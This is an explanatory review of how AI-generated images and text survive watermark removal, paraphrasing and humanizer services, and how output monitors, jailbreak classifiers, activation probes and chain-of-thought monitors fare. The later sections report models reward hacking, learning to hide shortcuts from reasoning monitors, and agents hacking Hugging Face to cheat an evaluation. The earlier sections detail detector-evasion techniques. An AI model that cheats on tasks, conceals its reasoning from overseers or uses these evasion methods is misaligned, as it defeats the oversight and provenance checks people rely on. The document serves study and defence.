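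Twelve of the 23 methods are conventional distortions, such as filtering and geometric changes, which people also apply for innocent reasons. A detector that recognizes them would flag many honest users' pictures. The comparison pictures did not include the compression that platforms apply, so the study doesn't show how often such compression would cause a false alarm. Detection was weakest in a case that matters for AI-generated images, when the generator itself had added the watermark and a diffusion model had then regenerated the picture. The AUC in that case was only 0.76 to 0.79 at the larger of two picture sizes.

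An examiner who doesn't know which method was used could run all 23 detectors. But if each wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures and they err independently, together they would flag about 21% of them. Yang and colleagues instead suggest choosing a detector when other evidence points to a particular tool.

A general detector avoids this problem but misses more. In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) trained one on four removers. It caught 67.5% to 99.8% of the removers' output at a false positive rate of 1%, and 25% to 82% at 0.1%. When they left one remover out of training and tested the detector on it, the average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.902. The AUC for DiffPure, a diffusion-based remover, fell to 0.767.

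Their detector seems to detect more than AI generation. It flagged only one of 1,000 pictures made from scratch by a recent generator, FLUX.1, although one of the removers in its training data used the same model.

Evennou and Kijak conclude that forgers must accept either detection or a serious loss of quality. Their results for DiffPure don't fully support this. DiffPure removed one of the two watermarks, TrustMark, from 98% of the pictures and did less visible damage than the other removers by their perceptual measure. The forensic detector flagged only a quarter of its output at the strict threshold. If the watermark check and the forensic detector err independently, about 73% of those pictures would evade both at that threshold, and 32% at the looser one.

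| Study | What the examiner's detector learned from | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goonatilake and Ateniese, separate detectors | Thousands of pictures from the remover in question | 99.1–99.95% | 94–99.8% |
| Goonatilake and Ateniese, one detector | All six removers | 97.6% | 82.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, separate detectors | 100 pictures from the method in question | 83–88% on average | Not reported |
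| Evennou and Kijak, one detector | All four removers | 67.5–99.8% | 25–82% |

The rows differ in their pictures, watermarks and removers, so the number of training examples isn't the only possible reason for the gaps.

In February 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that they "did not find obvious consistent artifacts" in pictures after diffusion regeneration. This seems to conflict with all of these later studies, which found that networks can detect traces of very similar methods. But Guo and colleagues did not report training a detector to look for artifacts, so their observation mainly shows that the traces aren't obvious.

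### Why traceless removal is possible in principle

These failures don't prove that every remover must leave a trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that a remover can leave no trace in an idealized kind of picture, by describing one whose output has exactly the same distribution as clean pictures.

They divide a picture into the content s, which the forger must preserve, and the fine detail c, which can change within the fidelity budget. Among clean pictures with the content s, the detail follows some distribution R_s. A watermark with the key k changes this to a different distribution, M_k,s, but doesn't affect how often each kind of content occurs. The remover keeps s and replaces c with new detail c′, using a random rule T_s that doesn't depend on the key. For detail with a finite number of possible values, the rule must satisfy

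d((s, c), (s, c′)) ≤ τ for every replacement it can make

Σ M_k,s(c) · T_s(c, c′) = R_s(c′) for every key k

where the sum runs over all possible details c. The second line requires each kind of new detail to appear exactly as often as it does in clean pictures. Since the content hasn't changed either, the whole picture then has the clean distribution. No test of the image can do better than chance, even with unlimited computing power and the secret key. The watermark verifier flags such a picture only at its ordinary false positive rate.

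Suppose that the lowest bits of 1,000 pixels behave like independent coin flips in clean pictures, and a watermark sets them to a secret pattern. The forger can replace all 1,000 with new random bits. No pixel changes by more than one level, and the result is statistically identical to a clean picture.

Real pictures are much harder to handle, because even their faintest details depend on the scene, neighbouring pixels and how the camera or generator works. The forger would have to decide what counts as content, learn how the remaining detail varies in clean pictures with that content, and draw new detail from that distribution without exceeding the budget. Nobody knows how to do this for Stable Diffusion or for the watermarks in the study. This is a version of Böhme and Kirchner's competition for the best image model, except that the forger now needs an exact model. Better generators may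 bring forgers closer, but the proof gives no estimate of how close they need to get.

The natural comparison for an AI image whose watermark has been removed is the same generator's output without a watermark. A remover that matched this output perfectly would hide the removal, but a passive detector could still recognize the image as AI-generated.

A removal is easier to hide if an ordinary edit destroys the watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese point to recent work in which cropping and resizing erased a watermark based on a pseudorandom code. An examiner may be able to tell that someone cropped and resized the picture, but that is weak evidence of deliberate removal if most pictures online have also been cropped and resized.

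### What retraining does for passive detectors

Examiners can also retrain the detectors that look for AI-generated images, but the benefit depends on what they add to the training data. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four older detectors on pictures from newer generators. This helped the detectors recognize pictures from those generators, raising the AUC of one from 0.46 to 0.99 and that of another from 0.68 to 0.95. It did not help them recognize altered pictures, and attacks with full access to the retrained detectors still reduced the AUC of all four to 0.00.

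Adversarial training includes the attack in the training process. In each round, the examiner alters the training pictures to fool the current detector, then corrects the detector's mistakes on them:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, y for the correct label of the picture x, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner step finds the most damaging change δ within the limit ε, and the outer step adjusts the detector to withstand it.

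Studies differ on how well adversarial training works. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025), small changes to pictures, made with full access to the detector, reduced its accuracy to almost zero, and adversarial training restored it to about its level on unaltered pictures. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* concludes that adversarial training "cannot be directly applied" to detecting AI-generated images, although it is effective in other fields. Mavali and colleagues got a mixed result in a preliminary experiment, where their more robust detector resisted much of the attack but became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

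The choice of attack could explain part of the disagreement. A detector may withstand the attacks its designers tried and fail against others. Mavali and colleagues found a detector that held up well against changes designed to fool substitute detectors, but not against changes designed to fool it directly. Adversarial training prepares a detector only for the kind of change it was trained on, usually small adjustments to pixel values. A forger can instead regenerate the picture, which changes it in a different way.

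The reconstruction-based detectors that Demchenko and colleagues attacked need no training, which makes them easy to apply to new generators. But an examiner can't make them more resistant by training them on examples of attacks, and would have to change the method itself.

### Who moves last

A forger with a copy of the examiner's detector can test pictures in private and publish only one that passes. In the test of 750 pictures, the random walk succeeded once in 150 attempts. At that rate, such a forger would need about 150 attempts on average, though one success is too few to estimate the rate well. A forger without the examiner's detector has to rely on substitutes, which were not good enough in the search on 30 pictures.

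The forger may also need the picture to fool people for only a few hours. Eddoubi and colleagues mention a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that affected the stock market in 2023, although people quickly exposed it. Guo and colleagues similarly point out that a failed watermark check may hint that someone removed the mark, but that by then the picture is already in circulation.

The detector also has to check pictures that haven't been through a removal tool. Evennou and Kijak calculate that a platform checking a million images a day at a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If 100 of the million had been through DiffPure, the detector would catch about 25 of those, so only about one flag in 41 would be correct. The researchers therefore recommend using the detector to monitor a small number of prominent accounts or to choose which pictures a person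 should review.

However, the forger can't change a picture after someone else has saved it. Of the altered pictures, 99.97% fooled the detector that existed when the forger made them, but the next detector detected them all. If investigators learn years later which remover a forger used, they can run it on 100 pictures of their own, train a detector on the results and apply it to the old file.

This is more useful to a court or a historian than to a newsroom that has to decide the same day. It also depends on who kept the file and in what form. Compression may have removed much of the evidence from a copy taken from a social network, as the results for UnMarker show. An archive that expects to re-examine a picture should therefore save the earliest version it can get.

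## Whether text keeps a trace after rewriting

A 300-word essay has no sensor noise or compression grid for an examiner to test, and readers can see every word a forger changes. But a forger can replace almost every word of a text and keep its meaning, and a comparable change to a photograph is hardly possible.

The idea behind Goonatilake and Ateniese's traceless remover also applies to text, where a rewriter can preserve the meaning and express it in new wording. But most rewriters are language models, so they may replace one model's traces with another's.

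### What text detectors and watermarks measure

Some passive detectors measure how predictable a text is. The examiner takes the probability that a language model gives to each word w_i and combines these into the text's perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(w_i | earlier words) )

Here N is the number of words. AI text tends to have low perplexity because generators favour likely words. Two widely tested open detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, refine this idea. Other detectors, including the commercial services GPTZero and Pangram, learn the difference from examples of human and AI writing. They can pick up stylistic habits, such as the overuse of "quietly" that Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions.

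The best-studied text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a secret key and the preceding words to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" at each step. The generator then makes green words somewhat more likely. An examiner with the key reconstructs the lists, counts the green words G and computes

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. Suppose γ is 0.25 and a text has 200 words. Someone without the key would use about 50 green words by chance. If the text has 100, z is 8.2, far above the 2.3 that keeps false positives at 1%. If a rewrite preserves only 20 of the original words, the expected count falls to 55 and z to 0.8. The real damage can be greater, because changing a word also changes the green list for the words after it.

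Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. It uses a key to make the random choice between plausible words, without changing the odds of each word. A word can't carry the watermark if it is the only right one, as happens in many factual statements and much computer code.

### What one text can reveal

In 2023, two groups reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether AI text can be detected reliably. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) related how well the best possible detector could do on a single text to the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

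Every detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Adding up the area under that limit gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. A detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

The proof holds for any two sources and any detector, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and support this with simulations and estimates because TV is very difficult to measure exactly from samples. A watermark can make TV large for someone who has the key, but the limit applies again if a rewriter's output comes close to human writing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that a watermark test must then either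 miss many rewritten texts or flag many human ones.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but apply it to a collection of texts. If an examiner has n independent texts that all come from the same source, the relevant distance is

TV_n ≈ 1 − exp(−n · I)

where I is a positive number unless human and machine writing have exactly the same distribution. TV_n therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. When TV is small, the number of texts needed for a given AUC can grow as 1/TV², so halving the distance can require four times as many texts.

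Suppose a feature appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of human posts. At a false positive rate of 1%, testing a single post for this feature catches only 1.5% of AI posts. But if the examiner collects 100 independent posts from each account and flags accounts where at least 52 have the feature, the test catches about 96% of AI accounts at roughly the same false positive rate.

The two results are compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a platform checking whether a bot runs an account, with perhaps hundreds of posts to examine. A teacher often has one essay, whose sentences depend on each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts. The assumption of a single source also fails if someone writes half of an account's posts by hand. Both results assume that the two distributions are known exactly, which is never true for a real detector.

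### Removing a text watermark

Watermarks have become harder for a forger to avoid since the EU's marking requirement took effect. Search Engine Journal reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice on marking. OpenAI had dropped an earlier watermarking plan in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

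Sadasivan and colleagues showed early on that rewriting removes such marks. They ran passages of about 300 words or word pieces through a paraphrasing model several times. Human raters gave one of the top two scores for preserving content to 70% of the passages rewritten by DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing.

Later studies also tested SynthID. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) paraphrased short texts from a small model. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary paraphrasing with paraphrasing guided by a passive detector. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) also tried translation. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

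| Study | Watermark | Rewriting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Green list | Repeated paraphrase | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| Masrour and colleagues | SynthID | Paraphrase | 66.5% | 1.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Green list | Paraphrase | 100% | 29.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Green list | Guided paraphrase | 100% | 13.1% |
| *Robust Text Watermarking* | SynthID | Paraphrase | 99.9% | 35.1% |
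| *Robust Text Watermarking* | SynthID | Translation into German | 99.9% | 1.6% |

After translation, SynthID's detection rate is barely above the false positive rate, so almost none of the watermark remains. Better paraphrasers also seem to leave less of a watermark. In *VOW* (2026), none of the watermarks compared remained reliably detectable after GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the text.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If a paraphrase leaves 30% of the words green where chance would give 25%, z is 1.6 for 200 words and 4.5 for 1,500. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested texts of 1,500 words or word pieces after one round of paraphrasing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard z-test detected 42% of them, and a test that examines the text in separate windows detected 84%. Some windows had survived the paraphrase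 with little change. If a rewrite replaces everything, no surplus of green words remains, so length doesn't help.

Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, and says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That point is fair when a person rewrites every sentence, but less persuasive when another model does the rewriting.

### Rewriting against passive detectors

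Paraphrasing also defeated many passive detectors in 2023. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, it cut the detection rate of a learned detector from OpenAI from 100% to 60% at a 1% false positive rate. A year later, in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks and colleagues paired texts that a detector caught with texts that it missed, then trained a generator to produce text more like the second kind.

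Ordinary paraphrasing has since become less effective. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that DIPPER raised the AUC of five out of nine detectors, because the paraphraser leaves its own signature. But at a fixed threshold, all nine caught fewer AI texts. Binoculars, for instance, gained 0.08 in AUC while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. The most damaging attacks in that study were much cruder. Inserting invisible characters reduced one detector's detection rate to zero, although an examiner can prevent this by deleting them before running the test.

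A forger can do better by using a detector as a guide. In Cheng and colleagues' method, a language model paraphrases the text, and at each word a detector picks the most human-looking of the model's likely candidates. They guided the paraphrase with one open detector and tested the results on others. At a false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 77% to 14% for MAGE, from 32% to 0.3% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 12% to 4% for RADAR, which its designers had trained to withstand paraphrasing. GPT-4o rated the quality of 87% of the paraphrases at 4 or 5 out of 5. The attack clearly works against detectors other than the one that guided it, but two of these three were already missing most AI text.

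*StealthRL* (2026) instead trains the paraphraser itself, rewarding each rewrite y of a text x according to

R(x, y) = R_det(y) + 0.1 · R_sem(x, y)

R_det is high when two open detectors give the rewrite a low AI score, and R_sem measures how closely its meaning matches the original's. The weights make evasion the main goal. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested the published paraphraser against two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, and found that it did not evade them while preserving enough meaning to be useful. A substitute detector can therefore be a poor guide to a commercial one, as it was for the image service Hive.

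Xu and colleagues found a different weakness when they gave the same human-written opening sentences to a base version of Llama 3, trained only to continue text, and a version further trained as an assistant. GPTZero's average estimated probability that a human wrote the continuation was 97% for the base model and 30% for the assistant. Pangram's averages were 99% and 17%. These detectors seem to recognize the effects of assistant training more than machine writing in general.

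That doesn't show that base-model text has reached the limit in Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem. Pangram's developers have said such text is outside their detector's scope, and a detector trained on it might do better.

Xu and colleagues turned base models into paraphrasers and applied them repeatedly. The texts looked more human with each round, but their meaning drifted. In one example, a news report mentioned criticism of London's police in 2016. After ten rounds, the date had become November 2018. Both detection services rated that version 100% human, and an AI judge still scored its meaning 9 out of 10.

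In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) measured this loss on tasks with stricter requirements, including answering from a document and following exact instructions. They also tested an AI agent that assembles its answers mostly from a base model's text. The table gives averages over four sets of tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Text | Quality | Pangram 4's AI score |
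|---|---|---|
| The agent's own writing | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Ten rounds of Xu and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Assembled mostly from base-model text | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The paraphrased texts lost most of their quality on the two strict tasks. After ten rounds of paraphrasing, 89% of the short stories were still coherent, but Pangram still gave the stories an average AI score of 0.73. The assembled answers kept much more of their quality but cost up to 30 times as much to produce. In one set of tasks, they also relied on text copied from the user's own documents, and Pangram's score for the agent's unaided writing there was only 0.13.

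When the agent had no base model, letting it query Pangram up to 15 times per text hardly helped. The average score was still 0.75, although Dhingra and Pruthi ran only 30 examples per set. The agent received feedback that its writing looked like AI, but it could not easily write differently.

Mixing in other text also dilutes a watermark. Dhingra and Pruthi had no access to Claude's watermark detector, so they simulated a green-list mark on the agent's own words. They estimate that, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, an examiner would catch fewer than 2% of the assembled answers in three sets of tasks and 40% in the fourth, where the answers were longer and the agent wrote more of them itself.

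### Humanizer services

Many people try to evade detection with commercial "humanizers", websites that rewrite AI text. Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Some produced fluent text, while others added invented citations or strings of question marks. The researchers then retrained their own detector with output from the better tools. Only 0.68% of the training texts were humanized. These included human essays that had gone through the same tools, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting itself.

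| Detector | Humanized AI essays caught at 5% false positives | Caught at the usual threshold | False positives at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28% | 30% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 60% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Pangram's detector before retraining | 96% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's detector after retraining | 98% | 97% | 3.4% |

With false positives fixed at 5%, retraining improved detection by less than three percentage points, because the original detector was already good at recognizing these texts. Retraining seems to solve the problem at the usual threshold, but the false positive rate there also rose more than tenfold.

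Masrour and colleagues also trained a humanizer on rewrites that had fooled their detector. The detector still caught 93% of its output at the usual threshold. They suggest that the language model behind the humanizer leaves patterns that such training can't erase. But they made only one attempt, and a determined forger would keep training the humanizer against the detector.

More recent results vary widely, even for the same service. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 research abstracts, then ran the results through Undetectable AI. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. At the same threshold, neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Masrour and colleagues had rated this service among the worst for quality and left such tools out of their main tests, so the two studies don't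 directly conflict.

But *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a public benchmark of humanizers from October 2026, found the reverse. Seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average probability of 0.13 of being human-written, the lowest of 11 services, and WriteHuman's the highest, at 0.96. The difference from Karr and colleagues' result could come from the texts, the settings or updates to the detectors, so a humanizer's success rate may not last long.

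Wang and colleagues also checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived rewriting. Each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one of these in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted passages were sample phrases that could be reworded without harm, but ten of the services also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. WriteHuman changed 13 of 56 numbers. The services that evaded detection better did not reliably make more errors, though, and each service had only 20 relevant documents. A careful user could also correct the errors by hand, but would lose some of the time the service saved.

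Humanizers leave traces of their own. In Karr and colleagues' study, humanizing made the abstracts longer, with fewer long words and a less varied vocabulary. Pangram 4 reports separately whether it finds signs of humanizing. People can notice such signs too. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), humanized articles did not fool experienced readers as a group, even though the researchers had told the model which clues those readers looked for.

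The usual detectors miss some of these traces. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on government texts that an AI had redrafted and an open humanizer had then rewritten. Four, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught 5 to 20% of the texts at a false positive rate of 5%. The fifth, Jev, a general model for choosing between options with no special training for this task, caught 57% when asked only who had produced the text. The AI drafts were deliberately full of stock AI phrasing, which may have made the task easier. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same human texts that they used for the test.

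## Whether the lessons apply to monitors of model outputs

An output monitor checks whether an AI system's output breaks its operator's rules, not where the output came from. The monitor may read the model's answers, its actions (such as the commands it runs on a computer), or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write before answering.

A user who wants forbidden content can try to evade a monitor much as a forger evades an image detector. But a monitor can also miss such content when nobody is trying to evade it, because training can teach a model to avoid whatever the monitor flags.

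### Testing for the worst case

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's system for stopping its Claude models from giving detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. One classifier screens the request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each word or word piece w_t estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. It cuts the answer off as soon as

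p(harmful | w_1, …, w_t) > threshold

With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. As with image detectors, an average like this is a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who finds a method that works on most questions, which Sharma and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, can keep using it.

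They therefore invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault kept delivering text after the classifier had flagged it. But these people attacked an early prototype that refused far more ordinary requests than the version in the automated test, so their results don't show that the more practical version was equally hard to beat.

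Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in a similar way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
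| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| A check of the model's internal states, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system has the lowest rate of weaknesses found per attempt, but one discovery is little evidence. If it were as weak as the first system and attempts were independent, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the last system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

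Testers who adapt to a monitor find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses, and what they find depends on who they are. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A user trying to evade an output monitor can also degrade the output only so far, because a disguised answer still has to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one method of disguise and to 49% with another. Someone who can't check the answers would take a considerable risk in relying on them, but the gap between the two methods suggests that other disguises may reduce accuracy less.

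### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks all of a service's traffic needs a much lower false positive rate than the 1% common in image forensics. The 2025 classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the newest system refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. If 50 of the million were real attempts to get forbidden help, at least 450 of those refusals would affect other users, such as chemistry students. Cunningham and colleagues present the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as a large improvement, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own tests, so most of the reduction doesn't come from the new design. Threshold settings or the mix of traffic may explain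 more of it.

### What the operator can see and do

The operator has the model's complete answer, the request that led to it and the user's earlier requests, while the examiner of a photograph may have only a single compressed copy from an anonymous account. Context alone seems to help a great deal, since the classifier that read requests and answers together had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the two separate classifiers.

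The operator can also see a user testing ways to evade the monitor. A forger who queries a public image detector can test a few versions and publish the best, but testers in the reward programme made about 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, they would have made about 3,400 attempts in the 30 hours it took to find the last system's one serious weakness. An operator could notice that many attempts on one account and limit the user's queries or close the account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists account enforcement and monitoring after launch among its safeguards. As with image detectors, though, a careful user could spread the attempts over many accounts.

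An operator that owns the model can inspect its internal states as well. For every word piece it reads or writes, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe combines them into one score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over neighbouring word pieces so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

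A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. By their estimate, it needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per word piece than a small separate classifier. In their newest system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier, and the system then uses both scores to determine whether to refuse.

The probe and the classifier also disagreed more often than two ordinary classifiers did about how suspicious an exchange was. This is useful because, as in image forensics, additional tests help most if they don't all fail on the same cases. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a different problem, models that cheat on their tasks, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. An image forger can adjust every pixel directly, but a user can influence a model's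 activations only through the request.

The operator's greatest advantage may be that it can withhold an answer before anyone sees it. It loses this advantage when its monitor works more slowly. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a system OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed the company's coding-agent sessions after they had ended, then passed suspicious cases to people. A review at that stage can reveal a harmful action but is too late to prevent it.

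These advantages also depend on the operator using them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its monitor for written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described several layers of monitoring, from activation probes through automated investigation to human response.

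An operator can even suspend the model it monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

### How training removes the sign and leaves the behaviour

The operator also controls how the model learns, which creates a danger with no close equivalent in a newsroom. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training makes the highest-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. If a monitor notices shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, an obvious remedy is to subtract points whenever it does:

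reward = task score − penalty if the monitor flags the reasoning

Suppose an honest attempt earns one point 40% of the time, a shortcut always earns one point, and the penalty for openly discussing a shortcut is one point. Honest attempts then average 0.4 points, openly discussed shortcuts earn nothing, and unmentioned shortcuts earn one point. Training will therefore favour any attempts that happen to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The model doesn't have to plan any deception, and the developer may believe that it is training honesty.

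Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this effect in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one language model to monitor another's reasoning while the second learned to write software. The monitor was useful because the reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the second model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A text generator trained against a detector similarly learns to evade it, though in that case evasion is the developer's goal.

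Google later found the same pattern by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

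*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If that reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model apparently still mentioned most shortcuts, but in fewer or different words. An operator who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown.

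The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the change.

Such pressure doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The damage probably depends on how much pressure is applied and how often the model already takes shortcuts.

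Written reasoning is vulnerable because it can change freely as long as the model still reaches a high-scoring answer. A photograph or an essay can be altered far less before it stops serving its purpose. Code that cheats, however, has to contain the cheat, which is how Google could still count the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

### Restoring what training has hidden

In image forensics, an examiner who discovers a new attack can safely train a detector on it. A model's operator can likewise train its monitor on new attacks, but should be wary of training the model itself on the monitor's classifications.

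Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to make reasoning informative again without using a monitor at all. For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each consisting of reasoning z and an output o. Attempt i earns the reward

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where π is the probability the model assigns to an output, |o_i| is the output's length, and the sum runs over all n attempts. The reward is high if the reasoning makes its own output much more likely than the reasoning from the other attempts would. Reasoning that could precede any output earns almost nothing. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

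They tested this on a small model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the model's shortcuts and wrongly flagged 2.9% of its other solutions, so a flagged solution was less likely to be a shortcut than an unflagged one. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other solutions. Without the second term, it caught 54.5% of shortcuts but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other solutions. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, because a model trained only to write more still concealed about 96% of its shortcuts.

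This is a real recovery, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the shortcuts. The method is also untested against a forger who adapts to it, since nobody trained the repaired model to evade the monitor again.

Reasoning can become less informative even when no monitor influences training. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly, as developers do to save money. On difficult science questions, a judge rated the completeness and readability of its reasoning at 3.48 out of 4, down from 3.79. Their method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping about 80% of the reduction in length.

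A greater threat to monitoring may be that models need to write down less of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning, and that OpenAI found it substantially harder to monitor. Google also calls Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, but says its reasoning remains legible and that the model does not spontaneously try to obscure it. Image examiners have faced a similar problem, as new generators stopped making the errors that older detectors relied on.

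A model might also learn to hide its reasoning deliberately. OpenAI has observed models reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee them, and warns that they may stop writing such thoughts down. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning better than any other current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements, including the share of harmful behaviour that their monitors miss and how much it helps to read a model's reasoning as well as watch its actions. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Each of the five measurements they recommend had been published by at least one of the companies, but no company had published all five.

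## Whether a detector that can be evaded is still worth using

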